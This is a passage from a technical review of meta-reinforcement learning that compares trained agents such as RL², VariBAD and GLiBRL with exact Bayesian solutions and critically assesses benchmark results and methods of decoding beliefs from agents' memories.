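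The later paper *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* describes an agent that adapts to new tasks only by updating its posterior, without gradient steps. The paper reports that this method had the best overall results of nine, including RL², VariBAD, PEARL and MAML, on unseen locomotion and Meta-World tasks. But the comparison is between complete systems, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from the exact posterior update. The policy also receives only the posterior's means, so it cannot distinguish between beliefs that have the same means but different uncertainty.

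### When the best policy does not adapt

An agent that ignores the evidence may still be Bayes-optimal. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) uses a two-armed bandit as its test case. One arm always pays 0, and the other arm's average payout is drawn from a Gaussian with mean −1, so pulling it is usually a mistake.

If this Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1, the uncertain arm is better in 16% of trials. If a single pull reveals the arm's average, that pull loses 1 point in expectation and gains an expected 0.083 points for each remaining pull, because the agent returns to the arm only when its average is positive. Trying the arm is therefore worthwhile only in trials of at least 14 pulls.

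Noise greatly raises the trial length at which exploring becomes worthwhile. If individual payouts vary around the average with a standard deviation of 3, an agent that explores for a fixed number of pulls and then commits to one arm needs a trial of about 370 pulls. Lange and Sprekeler calculate the optimum for such fixed schedules. A fully Bayes-optimal agent could stop exploring early after bad results, so it would begin to explore in shorter trials. In even shorter trials, the best policy is to choose the safe arm every time, even though the other arm is better in one trial out of six.

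Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² agents for many combinations of trial length, noise and variation between tasks, and the agents behaved largely as the calculation predicted. They explored and adapted in some settings and always chose the safe arm in others, with a sharp boundary between the two. For trials of 100 pulls, Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on a task just inside the region where exploring was better. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, but some learned to explore and others never tried the uncertain arm. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike.

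Near the boundary, the two strategies earn almost the same return, and each does better than the compromises between them, so training can settle on either one. The strategy an agent learns depends on the length of the training trials as well as the task distribution. An agent trained on short trials may have learned a fixed habit, and it will not necessarily explore when given more time at test.

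### Tasks that change during a trial

If a task can change without warning, the agent also needs a prior over the changes. Genewein and colleagues varied this prior in their 2023 experiments with coins whose bias changes. In one version, a sequence of 256 tosses had a 50% chance of a change at its midpoint. Each half then had a 50% chance of a change at its own midpoint, and so on. In another, the changes came at regular intervals, and the networks learned this regularity well enough to predict about as accurately as an algorithm that was given the times of the changes.

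Genewein and colleagues then tested networks on sequences whose stretch lengths were drawn uniformly from 1 to 256 tosses. Networks trained on the midpoint rule performed slightly better than the exact Bayesian algorithm for that rule, and those that had matched the algorithm most closely in training seemed to perform worst. Because of imperfect learning, some networks relied less on an assumption that no longer held. Networks trained with another rule for the changes, however, performed almost exactly like the Bayesian algorithm for that rule on both familiar and unfamiliar sequences.

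These were prediction tasks with one bit of information per step. Genewein and colleagues note that changes are often easier to detect in richer data; for example, a single image from a video game may identify the game.

### Training an agent to be cautious

Unless it can learn more, a Bayes-optimal agent treats a probability that comes only from its prior the same way as one backed by good evidence, but many people do not. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and green balls and another holds an unknown mixture of the two. People tend to prefer the first urn whether they are betting on red or on green. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both choices, since red and green cannot both have a chance below one half. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion and disagree about whether it is rational.

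*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) describes a form of caution in which the agent keeps several priors and values each option using the prior that gives it the lowest expected payout. Suppose that three priors put the average payout of arm A at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and that arm B pays 0.45 on average. An agent that weights the priors equally expects 0.5 from A and chooses it. The cautious agent values A at 0.3 and chooses B. As data accumulate, the three posteriors move closer together and the agent becomes less cautious.

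To train an agent to recognise such situations, Grau-Moya and colleagues first train several networks on the same familiar tasks. The networks end up with similar estimates of each action's value on those tasks, but their estimates usually differ on unfamiliar ones because they started from different random weights. The researchers then train a separate policy, which receives only these estimates, on the familiar tasks and some unfamiliar ones. The policy learns from the rewards how to act when the estimates conflict, becoming cautious if relying on them in those cases led to poor results and bold if it led to good ones. The researchers report that agents trained this way became sensitive to ambiguity.

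The further policy still maximises an average, now over a wider set of tasks, so its caution is right only if later surprises resemble those in training. Disagreement between networks is also an unreliable sign of an unfamiliar task when that task produces familiar observations. For example, several networks that had learned from coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 would all predict heads with a probability of about 0.76 after two heads from a fair coin, because two heads in a row are common in training.

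## Trained agents compared with exact Bayesian solutions

Theory predicts that a fully trained agent with enough memory will act Bayes-optimally on tasks from its training distribution. When a problem is small enough to solve exactly, researchers can test this by comparing the trained agent with the Bayes-optimal one. They can compare the agents' actions, what their memories hold, and how those memories change with each observation. A trained agent can match the optimal one in some of these respects but not others.

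### Behaviour, decoding and mutual simulation

The behavioural test runs both agents on the same tasks and compares their predictions or returns. For bandits, researchers usually compare returns, because several policies can be equally good. Comparing returns makes the test less sensitive because, as the two-pull example showed, a policy that never explores can earn almost the optimal return.

Decoding tests whether one can work out the exact belief from the agent's memory alone. Researchers fit a function from memory states to beliefs on some trials and measure its errors on others. Small errors mean that the memory contains the information, but not that the agent uses it. The memory may also contain a great deal of other information.

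Mutual simulation, which Mikulik and colleagues adapted from theoretical computer science, treats both agents as state machines. Call the machines N and M, and let u_N and u_M be the functions that update their memories after an input x. M simulates N if one can translate every memory state s of N into a state φ(s) of M such that

φ(u_N(s, x)) = u_M(φ(s), x),

and the two machines give the same output from s and φ(s). It then makes no difference whether one updates first and translates afterwards or the other way round. If each machine simulates the other, they count as computationally equivalent.

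Two coin predictors show why both directions matter. One counts heads and tails, while the other records the whole sequence of tosses. Both make the same predictions. Each sequence translates into one pair of counts, so the counter simulates the recorder. The reverse fails because the counts (1, 1) could come from either heads-tails or tails-heads. If the recorder stores these two sequences as +1 and −1, the translation with the smallest average squared error is 0, a memory state that the recorder never enters.

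This is the most demanding of the three tests, but even a perfect result would not show how an agent computes its updates. A machine that multiplies a prior by likelihoods and a machine that adds 1 to a count simulate each other exactly. Mutual simulation can therefore show that two agents keep track of the same distinctions, but it cannot establish the strongest version of the Bayesian claim.

### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

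In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues applied the behavioural and simulation tests to ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. The prediction tasks used coin tosses, draws from three categories, waiting times and Gaussian values, each with an unknown parameter that stayed fixed for the 20 steps of a trial. For each task, the researchers trained ten LSTM networks, a common type of recurrent network, to minimise log-loss in prediction or maximise return in bandits.

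After training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from that of the exact solutions. Training runs differed at first but then approached the Bayes-optimal policy along similar paths. In the examples shown, networks trained on 20 steps still did well up to step 30.

The benchmark for the bandits was slightly approximate because it chose arms by Gittins indices, which are not exactly optimal when a trial has a fixed number of pulls. It also needed no planning during the trial, because it could look up indices computed in advance. A network that closely matches the benchmark may therefore have learned to choose well without learning to look ahead.

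The exact solutions need two to four numbers, while the networks' memories had 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits. To compare them in the simulation test, the researchers reduced each network's memory to its main directions of variation, keeping as many as the exact solution has numbers. These directions still captured 88–97% of the variance. The researchers then trained a small neural network on 500 trials to learn the translation φ and tested it on another 500.

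The Bayesian agent simulated the trained networks with very small errors in both states and outputs. The networks simulated the Bayesian agent less accurately. When the researchers translated a Bayesian state into a network's memory and ran the network from there, its output often differed noticeably from the optimal one. Mikulik and colleagues think the networks keep redundant history, as the recorder does in the coin example.

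The procedure may have added to these errors. A translated state specifies only the main directions of the network's memory, and the researchers set all the others to their average values. If the network's output depends on one of those other directions, the translated state will produce the wrong output even if the main directions are right.

The successful direction supports the claim that these networks hold the information in the belief, but a network could do so without having learned to summarise its history as a Bayesian agent would. A network passes in this direction if its behaviour is nearly optimal and the exact belief can be decoded from its memory, and the recorder of coin tosses meets both conditions.

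### Why untrained networks allow good decoding

On the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues found low state errors even in untrained networks with random weights. They suspected a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network turns every history into a different memory state. A flexible enough function can then recover the belief from that state, even though the network has learned nothing about the task.

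For example, suppose a memory holds a single number that starts at 0. After each toss, it divides the number by 3 and adds 1 for heads or 2 for tails.

| Tosses | Memory | Counts (heads, tails) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1.33 | (2, 0) |
| Tails, heads | 1.67 | (1, 1) |
| Heads, tails | 2.33 | (1, 1) |
| Tails, tails | 2.67 | (0, 2) |

Every sequence leads to a different value, so a lookup table can recover the counts exactly, or any other fact about the sequence, such as whether the first toss was heads. Successful decoding therefore doesn't show whether the memory suits the task.

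In this example, old evidence fades quickly. After 20 tosses, the first one affects only about the ninth decimal place, so a little noise would erase its effect. Decoding from an untrained network is therefore easiest in short trials without noise, such as those in many of these experiments. Decoding from a trained network is evidence of learning only to the extent that it works better than it did before training.

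Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a similar problem with a stricter kind of test, which copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, one can match any network to any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, such a map perfectly matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for finding the indirect object of a sentence. Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem but assumes that networks store information linearly.

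An untrained network that records every history fails mutual simulation in the direction from the exact belief to the network, because no function, however complex, can map one pair of counts to two different memory states. The test protects less well against such networks if researchers first reduce the network's memory to a few dimensions, since this may remove some of the redundancy that the test should detect.

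### Belief decoding before and after training

Two studies measured how decoding changes with training. Both used problems with hidden states, a broader class that includes problems where the task is unknown.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of each action. In one task, an agent learns at the start of a T-shaped maze which way the treasure lies and has to remember this until the end of a corridor. They measured how many bits of information the networks' memory gives about the exact belief (the mutual information). Mutual information and return rose together during training. The correlation between them was 0.82 with a corridor of length 50, and between 0.53 and 0.60 in a longer maze, a maze with random movements and two mountain-walking tasks.

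The best networks in the shorter maze reached about 6.5 bits, close to the maximum of 6.67, and none with less than 5 bits achieved the best return. But a high total doesn't guarantee that the memory holds the most important part of the belief, the treasure's direction. The maze has 51 positions and two layouts, so position accounts for 5.67 of the 6.67 bits and direction for only one. A network that tracked its position perfectly but stored nothing about the direction would still score 5.67 bits, and would turn the wrong way half the time.

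Another experiment by Lambrechts and colleagues provides better evidence. They added hidden variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, along with noisy observations of them. During training, the network's memory came to hold more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. A network that only recorded its history would have kept information about both. The result also fits the earlier theoretical point that an agent needs only the parts of the belief that affect what it should do.

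Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, studied networks that predicted rewards but took no actions. In the basic task, an odour preceded a reward by 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. The reward always came in one version and was omitted one time in ten in the other. The exact belief was over 25 possible states, each defined by whether the animal was waiting for a reward or for the next odour and how long it had waited.

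After training, linear decoding, the only kind allowed, explained 61% of the variance of the exact beliefs in one version and 67% in the other. It had explained 38% and 41% before training, so about three-fifths of the final figures did not depend on training. Networks with suitably scaled random weights could predict rewards nearly as well as trained networks when only their output layer was trained.

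Networks with only two memory units learned to predict rewards accurately, even though linear decoding recovered much less of the belief from them than from larger networks. The expected reward is a single number, so a network can learn it without distinguishing all 25 states.

The clearest difference between trained and untrained networks was how their memories changed over time. In the version with missing rewards, the exact belief returns to its resting state about 15 time steps after an odour if no reward comes, and about 10 steps after a reward. Like the exact belief, all the trained networks took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward. The best untrained networks took about 200 steps after either, so their dynamics did not resemble the Bayesian update, even though decoding worked.

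In another task, the reward stayed small or large for five rounds in a row, much like an unknown task that stays fixed for a trial. The example network that Hennig and colleagues examined had a separate resting state for each reward size. But if no input came for long enough, its memory drifted to the same state for both sizes. An exact belief would not change just because time had passed. The states stayed separate for all the waiting times in training, so this departure from Bayesian inference never hurt the network's performance there.

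### Agents trained to predict

In 2025, Kuo and colleagues extended mutual simulation to six classes of task. To test whether training on predictions would bring an agent's memory closer to the exact belief, they compared RL² with the predictive agent described earlier. Both agents had a narrow layer, or bottleneck, between the recurrent memory and the policy. In the predictive agent, this layer and the memory were trained only on prediction.

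The tasks included an ordinary two-armed bandit and bandits whose reward probabilities switch without warning. In the Tiger task, one door hides a tiger and the other a treasure. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it opens the treasure's. It can also give up 1 point to listen for a hint about the tiger's location. The tasks also included a cart with a goal hidden at one end of its track, and the oracle bandit, which is Kuo and colleagues' name for the earlier eleven-arm problem with an informative arm.

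Both agents came close to the Bayes-optimal return on the easier tasks. The table shows how closely each agent's bottleneck matches the exact belief, measured by the errors (in hundredths) in translating states between the two.

| Task | Agent to belief, RL² | Agent to belief, predictive | Belief to agent, RL² | Belief to agent, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
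| Switching bandit, similar arms | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Moving tiger, hints 80% accurate | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart with a hidden goal | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

On the switching bandit and the moving tiger, the belief can be decoded from RL²'s bottleneck at least as well as from the predictive agent's, so decoding alone would show no advantage for prediction on these tasks. The difference appears when predicting the bottleneck from the belief, because RL²'s bottleneck also varies in ways that the exact belief does not.

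The improvement was mainly in the bottleneck. On the ordinary bandit, the predictive agent's recurrent memory was further from the exact belief than RL²'s, as measured by the error from the belief to the memory (21.37 versus 11.43). *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* describes RL²'s recurrent part as a state estimator and its output layer as a policy over beliefs.

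The results for the bottleneck fit this 2021 account fairly well, but the bottleneck does not feed back into the memory. The agent computes each new summary from its recurrent memory and the latest observation, rather than directly updating the previous compact belief as a Bayesian agent would.

The predictive agent also earned more on the hardest tasks. In the Tiger task, if the agent believes the treasure is behind a door with probability p, opening that door earns 110p − 100 on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.91. If the tiger stays in place and hints are 80% accurate, two matching hints raise p to 0.94. In the hardest version, hints are 70% accurate and the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step. Four matching hints then raise p to 0.905 and five raise it to 0.916, but p cannot exceed 0.924 however many hints the agent receives. An agent must track its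 belief precisely to tell when opening a door is worthwhile, and only the predictive agent came close to the Bayes-optimal return.

The oracle bandit was the other task where only the predictive agent approached the optimal return. RL²'s large translation errors there suggest that its memory poorly represented what the informative arm revealed, but the comparison alone doesn't show whether this caused its flawed policy or resulted from it.

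### Transfer and ablations

Kuo and colleagues then took agents trained on the hardest Tiger task, where hints were 70% accurate, and tested them with hints that were 80% accurate. The predictive agent's return was −15.94, which they describe as near-optimal, and RL²'s was −25.56. They take this as evidence that a better representation generalises better. However, RL² had already done worse on the training task, so its lower score may reflect a worse policy from the start. In a second test, they trained agents on oracle bandits whose best arm was always among arms 1–5, then moved them to bandits where it was among arms 6–10. The predictive agent learned the new tasks much faster.

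Ablations, which remove or change one part of a system at a time, gave mixed results. The predictive agent's training includes a Kullback–Leibler penalty that discourages large changes in its belief. Without this penalty, the output error from belief to agent rose from 3.26 to 59.34 hundredths on the oracle bandit and from 1.8 to 32.11 on the hardest Tiger task. On the switching bandits, the penalty made little difference, and removing it sometimes brought the bottleneck slightly closer to the exact belief.

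Training the memory on return as well brought no consistent improvement. Kuo and colleagues conclude that the better representations come largely from predictive learning. Their results support this for the easier tasks, but on the two hardest, prediction without the penalty was not enough. Testing an RL² agent with a similar penalty but no prediction would have helped separate the effects of prediction and the penalty.

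### Alchemy and the limits of exact comparison

All these comparisons need an exact solution, which restricts them to small problems. Even the cart, which moves continuously, has only two possible goals, so a single probability describes the belief. For most robot tasks, nobody can compute the exact belief or the Bayes-optimal policy. Researchers could still test whether two trained agents simulate each other, but they would need histories that cover a large share of what the agents might experience, and the result would not show whether either agent is Bayesian.

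*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) introduces a richer problem that still allows a close comparison. The player dips stones into potions to raise their value, then drops the stones into a cauldron to score points. The potions' effects follow hidden rules, called a "chemistry", which stay the same for ten rounds and then change. The 167,424 possible chemistries share regularities, such as potions coming in pairs with opposite effects.

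A computer can track the exact belief over this many chemistries, but planning optimally over all ten rounds would take too much computation. The benchmark, called the ideal observer, therefore plans only to the end of the current round. This makes it less than Bayes-optimal, though probably only slightly, because one round usually rules out most chemistries.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
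| Player told the chemistry | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| V-MPO agent, full 3D game | 156.2 |
| V-MPO agent, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random use of potions until a stone reaches its top value | 145.7 |
| IMPALA agent, full 3D game | 140.2 |

The ideal observer scores only about 4 points lower than it would if it knew the chemistry. The trained agents, both with memory, scored about 130 points or more below the ideal observer. In the symbolic version, which removes the difficulties of vision and movement, the agent scored no better, even after a billion training games.

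The agent's actions revealed enough about the chemistry to leave an ideal observer of the same games with little uncertainty, but the agent did not take advantage of this information. It used as many potions in the last round as in the first, whereas the ideal observer used fewer. A model that ignored the pairing of potions also fitted the agent's choices better than one that took the pairing into account.

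When Wang and colleagues gave the agent the ideal observer's belief as an extra input, its score on the symbolic version rose sharply and it used fewer potions in later rounds. So the agent could act well on a belief it had not learned to form. Training it to predict the chemistry and the numbers of stones and potions of each kind also brought its score close to the ideal observer's on the symbolic version, without extra information at test time. This suggests that the original training signal was at least part of the problem, as with RL² on the oracle bandit.

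*A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combined a learned transformer model of the symbolic game with tree search and clearly outperformed the earlier agents. In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) tested general-purpose language models on a text version of the game without training them for it. Some beat a heuristic without memory, but the models struggled to improve from round to round until the researchers prompted them to summarise what they had observed.

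## Whether better task inference improves performance

Exact solutions exist only for small problems, so on larger ones researchers compare average returns or success rates. A method that infers the task better than an otherwise similar method should do better on new tasks, but the methods being compared usually differ in several other ways.

### What the benchmarks test

Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD on six families of tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which simplified robots learn to move. In three families, the robot (an ant, a cheetah or a humanoid) has to run either forwards or backwards, so each family contains only two tasks. In the others, the unknown is a target speed, a goal position or the physical properties of the robot and its surroundings.

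Two tasks are a weak test of inference. The belief is a single probability and rewards come at every step, so a few steps are enough to identify the task. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps and the agent earns nothing until it knows which way to run. If that takes five steps, it loses 2.5% of the episode. An agent that infers half as fast loses only another 2.5%, which can easily be hidden by differences in how well the agents run.

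Meta-World uses a simulated robot arm. Its ML1 tests keep one skill and vary the goal, such as where the arm must push an object. In ML10, the agent trains on ten kinds of manipulation and is tested on five others, such as closing a door or pulling a lever. ML45 does the same with 45 training kinds. The agent's learned prior covers the test tasks in ML1 but mostly doesn't in ML10 and ML45. Scores on those two therefore depend heavily on how the network generalises beyond its prior, and Bayesian theory doesn't guarantee that it will generalise well.

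### VariBAD's lead over RL² and PEARL

On the MuJoCo tasks, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. Over ten training runs per task family, VariBAD earned more reward than RL² in five families and about the same in the sixth, where the cheetah has to find a target speed. In several families, VariBAD performed nearly as well as an agent that knew the task from the start. PEARL did well only from the third episode onward.

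Much of PEARL's early deficit comes from acting on one guess per episode. If the reward is the robot's speed in the required direction, and is negative when it runs the other way, an agent that picks a direction at random and keeps to it earns zero on average in its first episode, even if its belief is exactly right. An exact belief would rule out the wrong direction after that episode, but PEARL sometimes ran the wrong way in the second episode too, so how it updates its belief also matters. The training objectives also differed, since VariBAD and RL² were trained for return over two episodes, while PEARL was trained to do well after three to five.

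The ML1 results look more decisive. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Episode tested | Reach | Push | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 10 | 48 | 74 | 12 |
| PEARL | 10 | 38 | 71 | 28 |
| RL² | 10 | 45 | 87 | 24 |
| VariBAD | 1 | 100 | 100 | 29 |

VariBAD was the first method to solve two of the three tests fully, and it did so in its first episode. However, Zintgraf and colleagues took the other three methods' results from the 2019 paper that introduced Meta-World instead of rerunning them. The performance gap therefore includes the effects of any differences in code, tuning and training between the two groups.

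The 29% success rate for picking and placing is an average over 20 training runs. Six runs learned to solve the task, with a success rate of about 97%, and the other 14 learned nothing. With so few runs, the true share of runs that learn the task could be anywhere between about 15% and 52%, so the result does not show whether VariBAD or PEARL is better at it.

The paper's ablations give some idea of what the belief contributed. The size of the latent variable hardly mattered once it had more than two components. Even 1,000 components in the gridworld and 300 in a task where the ant looks for a goal reduced performance only slightly. More surprisingly, VariBAD did best on all the MuJoCo tasks when its decoder predicted only rewards, even for the walker, where the tasks differ in the walker's physical properties. A full posterior would also have to account for the observed movements, so here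 the agent performed better with a less complete inference target.

### Recurrent agents with better tuning

Later research weakened the case that plain recurrent agents need an explicit belief. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2022), Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov still trained recurrent networks on return, but they used separate ones for the policy and the value estimator, trained them off-policy and tuned how much history they received. They tested their agent on 21 environments from papers on six specialised methods, including some for meta-RL. In 18 of them, it learned faster and reached a higher final return than the corresponding specialised method.

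Beck, Vuorio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for meta-RL in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (2023). An ordinary recurrent agent did well, but it needed a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to reach its full potential. The hypernetwork turns the recurrent memory into the weights of the policy, so what the agent has learned about the task can change how it responds to every state. In a standard design, the memory is only an extra input. The recurrent agent with a hypernetwork had the best results of all the methods they evaluated, including specialised methods that train the agent to infer the task.

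Rankings can reverse when someone else runs the comparison. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* compares its method, GLiBRL, with seven others on ML10 and ML45, and ranks it against six of them on each task. ECET, TrMRL and AMAGO use transformers as memory. The table gives each method's rank averaged over the five test tasks and over training, where 1 is best.

| Method | ML10 | ML45 |
|---|---|---|
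| MAML | 2.25 | 2.48 |
| GLiBRL | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| ECET | 2.54 | 2.72 |
| RL² | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| TrMRL | 3.32 | 3.72 |
| AMAGO | 3.51 | 3.83 |
| VariBAD | 3.94 | 3.83 |

RL² ranks above VariBAD on both benchmarks, and MAML, which has no explicit belief, is first on one and second on the other. These ranks are crude. On one ML45 task, six of the seven ranked methods tie, presumably because none of the six ever succeeded. The paper used a stronger implementation of RL² and MAML from earlier hypernetwork research, but had to make its own adaptation of VariBAD for Meta-World. Neither this ranking nor the 2021 one settles whether RL² or VariBAD is better, but together they show that implementation can matter as much as the difference between the two designs.

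### Prediction, architecture or uncertainty?

VariBAD differs from RL² in at least three ways. Its encoder learns to predict, its recurrent memory receives no gradients from the return, and its policy takes variances as well as means as input. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that RL² learned more slowly and less stably because its recurrent network has to learn from the noisy return signal. In that case, the advantage would come from the training signal, and an encoder that doesn't represent uncertainty could have it too. The experiments by Kuo and colleagues also suggest that learning to predict helps, though on their hardest tasks it worked only when combined with a penalty on changes in the belief.

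None of the VariBAD ablations removes only the variances from the policy's input. The closest is the version without the Kullback–Leibler term, in which the variances collapsed but performance fell only slightly, so the explicit variances can't have contributed much on those tasks. The agent may still have used its uncertainty, because a network can also encode in the means that the goal hasn't been found yet, just as RL² has to encode this in its memory.

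The evidence for architecture is more direct, since adding a hypernetwork improves a recurrent agent without giving it a better objective for inference. A fair test of inference would hold architecture, algorithm, training data and tuning effort fixed and change only the accuracy of the belief. The Alchemy experiment comes close to this by giving the agent the ideal observer's belief as an extra input. The score rose sharply, so better inference can help when the task is hard to infer, but tasks in most MuJoCo families are not hard to infer.

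### Exact inference with learned features

GLiBRL goes further than VariBAD in making the inference itself correct. As described earlier, it models the reward as a weighted sum of learned features c plus noise, and only the weights and the noise level differ between tasks. With a Gaussian prior on the weights, the update is the standard one for linear regression:

precision′ = precision + Σ c cᵀ,

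mean′ = (precision′)⁻¹ × (precision × mean + Σ c r),

where the sums run over the observed transitions and r is the reward. The model handles movements in the same way. Since this posterior is exact, the probability of a task's data also has an exact formula, and training can maximise it directly. GLiBRL therefore needs no evidence lower bound and avoids the distortions that come with VariBAD's.

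On three MuJoCo families, GLiBRL outperformed PEARL by a factor of up to 1.8 after a million training steps each. It matched or outperformed RL², VariBAD and TrMRL, by a factor of up to 1.5, with a tenth of their training steps. The second comparison also reflects the choice of learning algorithm, because GLiBRL used SAC, which reuses old data, while the other three used PPO, which does not. The PEARL comparison avoids this problem because both methods used SAC, but it measures return from the first episode onwards, when PEARL acts on a guess about the task. Two of the three families also contain only two tasks, which leaves little room for exact inference to improve performance.

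On Meta-World, where all the rerun methods had the same number of steps, GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate on both benchmarks. But the paper's ablations suggest that exact inference alone was not enough. On ML10, the researchers kept the exact update and changed only the form in which the policy received the posterior means. Success rates were low when the policy received either the raw means or a learned transformation of them. Most of the improvement came from rescaling the means to a length of about 1, which made training much more stable.

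This rescaling discards information about uncertainty. Suppose a single weight has prior mean 0 and precision 1, its feature always equals 1, and the noise has variance 1. If the rewards average 1, the posterior mean is 0.5 after one observation and 0.9 after nine, so its size reflects how much evidence the agent has. After rescaling, it is close to 1 in both cases. With hundreds of weights, the direction of the vector of means can still change as evidence arrives, but its length no longer reflects the amount of evidence. The policy does not receive the posterior's covariances either, because they made training highly unstable. GLiBRL therefore calculates its uncertainty exactly but doesn't pass most of that information to the policy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it succeeds by weighing uncertainty as a Bayes-optimal agent would.

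More accurate prediction didn't reliably mean more success. One version of GLiBRL infers a separate noise level for each dimension of the state, and another also infers how the errors in different dimensions are correlated. The simpler version succeeded more often on ML10 and the more complex one on ML45, and in both cases the more successful version had larger prediction errors. According to the paper, this is likely because better policies reach more varied situations and larger rewards, which are harder to predict. Prediction error on an agent's own data is therefore a poor way to compare the quality of inference between agents.

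### Similarity, planning and beliefs without actions

SimBelief, from *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, is designed for tasks with rare rewards, where a method that learns its belief only by predicting rewards has little to learn from. SimBelief keeps a belief much like VariBAD's, trained to reconstruct the past, and adds another that places similar tasks close together. It measures how similar two tasks are by comparing their predicted rewards, their predicted next states, and the actions inferred from a change of state. The policy receives a weighted mixture of both beliefs.

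The paper tested SimBelief on six tasks, including three in which a simulated arm must reach for, push, or pick up and place an object. It reports better adaptation than PEARL, VariBAD and RL², and more robust performance on goals and speeds outside the training range. However, each method had only three training runs. SimBelief also reuses old data through SAC, which the original VariBAD and RL² do not, so part of the gain may come from SAC rather than from better task inference.

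SimBelief's second belief can help meta-training by organising the tasks so that success in one helps the policy learn others. This benefit would remain even if the belief during a trial were no more accurate than VariBAD's. The second belief is also not meant to make the posterior more accurate. If tasks differ only in where the goal is, ordinary movements carry no information about the goal until the agent gets close enough to see a change in reward, whatever inference method it uses.

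VariBASeD, the method by de Vries and colleagues, adds planning to a learned belief. Before each action, it simulates a set of possible futures, called particles, and updates the belief along each one. It gives more weight to futures with high rewards and estimated values, corrects the weights for errors in the learned belief, and resamples the particles by weight. The actions that remain after resampling serve as training targets for the policy. Unlike posterior sampling, this planning takes into account what the agent would learn.

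De Vries and colleagues tested it on two small problems with 30 training runs each. In a gridworld, planning with 32 particles and four steps of lookahead clearly beat planning with 8 particles and one step. Both numbers rose together, so it is unclear which one mattered. In the second problem, the agent searches for the best value of an unknown function. All the planners there looked one step ahead, and going from 8 to 32 particles made results slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the noise from using few particles helped the agent explore. Their RL² baseline didn't learn at all, and they acknowledge that poor tuning may be the reason. RL² came close to the optimum in the VariBAD gridworld, so its failure here is little evidence for the value of planning.

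*Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) takes a different approach with CRAFT, a transformer belief network that infers the task from states and rewards but not actions. This is meant to separate task inference from the policy, so that the belief network can be trained and reused independently. Soufi Enavati and colleagues report faster adaptation, better generalisation and more effective exploration on ML10 than earlier methods that infer a task representation.

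Leaving actions out of the belief network's input is risky from a Bayesian point of view. Suppose a slot machine has two arms, one that pays off 90% of the time and one that pays off 10% of the time, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The agent pulls an arm at random and wins. If the belief network receives the chosen arm as input, the odds that this arm is the better one become nine to one. Otherwise, a win has a probability of 0.5 under either possibility, so the belief can't change. Correct inference without actions would also depend on how the policy chooses them, which undermines the intended separation between inference and policy. For a robot arm the loss may be small, because two successive positions largely reveal the movement between them. CRAFT's results on ML10 therefore don't show how well inference without actions would work on problems where the action can't be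 recovered from the states.

### The exploration trap

The 14 failed VariBAD runs on picking and placing point to a difficulty that better inference alone doesn't remove. Gathering information increases reward only if the agent can already use it, but the agent can't learn to use information without gathering some, so it may learn neither skill.

The treasure hunt from the beginning shows how this happens. Suppose climbing the mountain costs 2 points, and an agent that sees the treasure and goes straight to it earns 10 points more than one that searches the grass. Let x be the probability that the agent climbs and y the probability that it makes use of what it sees. Its average gain over never climbing is

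x × (10y − 2).

The best policy has x = y = 1 and gains 8 points. But more climbing raises the return only if y is above 0.2, and the gradient for y is proportional to x. If training adjusts both probabilities by plain gradient ascent with the same step size, both skills grow when x + y starts above 0.2. When it starts below 0.2, the agent stops climbing, and y then stops improving because the agent never sees the treasure from above. Both outcomes are stable, even though the first scores 8 points more.

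Real training is noisier, but this could explain why the runs either solved the task or learned nothing. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect the same kind of failure and found that lengthening the episodes from 150 to 200 steps helped somewhat. The oracle bandit has the same structure, since trying its informative arm wastes a pull if the agent can't interpret the clue. A belief network trained on prediction reduces this problem, because the policy only has to learn to act on information the network has already extracted. Until the policy learns to do so, however, climbing still brings no benefit.

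### Bonuses during meta-training

HyperX, the method from the 2021 paper on hyper-state exploration, adds to VariBAD the two temporary bonuses described earlier, one for unfamiliar combinations of state and belief and one for places that the decoder predicts badly. In the example, a bonus of B for climbing changes the average gain to x × (10y − 2 + B). If B is above 2, the agent climbs more often even if it can't yet use what it sees, which gives it experience to learn from. Once the bonus is gone, the agent will go back to searching the grass unless x + y is above 0.2. An agent that already climbs often will meet this condition even if it still makes little use of what it sees.

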